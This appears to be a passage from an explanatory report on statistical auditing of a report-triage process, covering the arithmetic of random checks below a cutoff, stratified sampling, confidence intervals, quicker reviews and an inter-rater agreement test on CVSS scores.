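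Random checks reduce the number of serious reports the office finds. Suppose the top 100 reports in the ordering include 12 serious ones, spread evenly. Giving up the last ten places loses 1.2 of them. About nine of the 910 remaining reports are serious, so ten random checks find 0.1 on average, and the office finds about 1.1 fewer serious reports a month. On the bell-curve assumption, the last ten places contain only 0.5 serious reports, so the net loss is about 0.4.

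In return, the office gets its only unbiased estimate of what it misses, as well as verdicts on the kinds of reports that selective labels would otherwise leave out of the predictor's training data. But ten checks a month would find only about 1.2 serious reports a year, with a 30% chance of finding none. If the office finds one in a year's 120 checks, the 95% confidence interval for the share of skipped reports that are serious runs from 0.02% to 4.6%. The office might then be missing anything from 0.2 to 41 serious reports a month, when the true figure in the example is nine.

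The office can find more of the missed serious reports by checking more heavily just below the cutoff. On the bell-curve assumption, the first 100 reports below the cutoff contain about 3.5 of the missed serious reports, and the next 810 contain about 5. If the office draws five reports from each group, it finds about 2.5 serious reports a year, twice as many as with a plain draw. It also learns whether the cutoff is in the right place. To estimate the total number missed, it must count each report from the upper group as 20 and each from the lower group as 162, and the estimate is about as rough as with a plain draw. Putting all ten checks in the upper group would find about four serious reports a year, but the office would learn nothing about the lower group, which contains more than half of the missed ones.

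The better way to measure misses is to make each check quicker. Suppose a reviewer can read a report carefully in a tenth of the time that an investigation takes. Eight of the ten places would then cover 80 readings a month, leaving two for investigating whatever looked serious. Over a year, the office would read 960 skipped reports, of which about nine would be serious. If it recognized all nine, it could estimate that it was missing between 4 and 16 serious reports a month. That range is narrow enough to distinguish a good method from random selection, which would miss about 18 a month. The true number of misses would be somewhat higher, because the readings will overlook some serious cases.

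Small samples are much better for measuring common problems than rare ones. The auditors of the vulnerability database had two of their specialists independently score each of 72 randomly sampled flaws. For the 69 they completed, the specialists gave identical answers to the CVSS questions for only eight. Even at the top of the margin of error, agreement would be below a quarter. An AI office could run the same test in a few days by having two people answer its point score's questions for 70 recent reports. If they disagree that often, the office should fix the questions before working on the weights.
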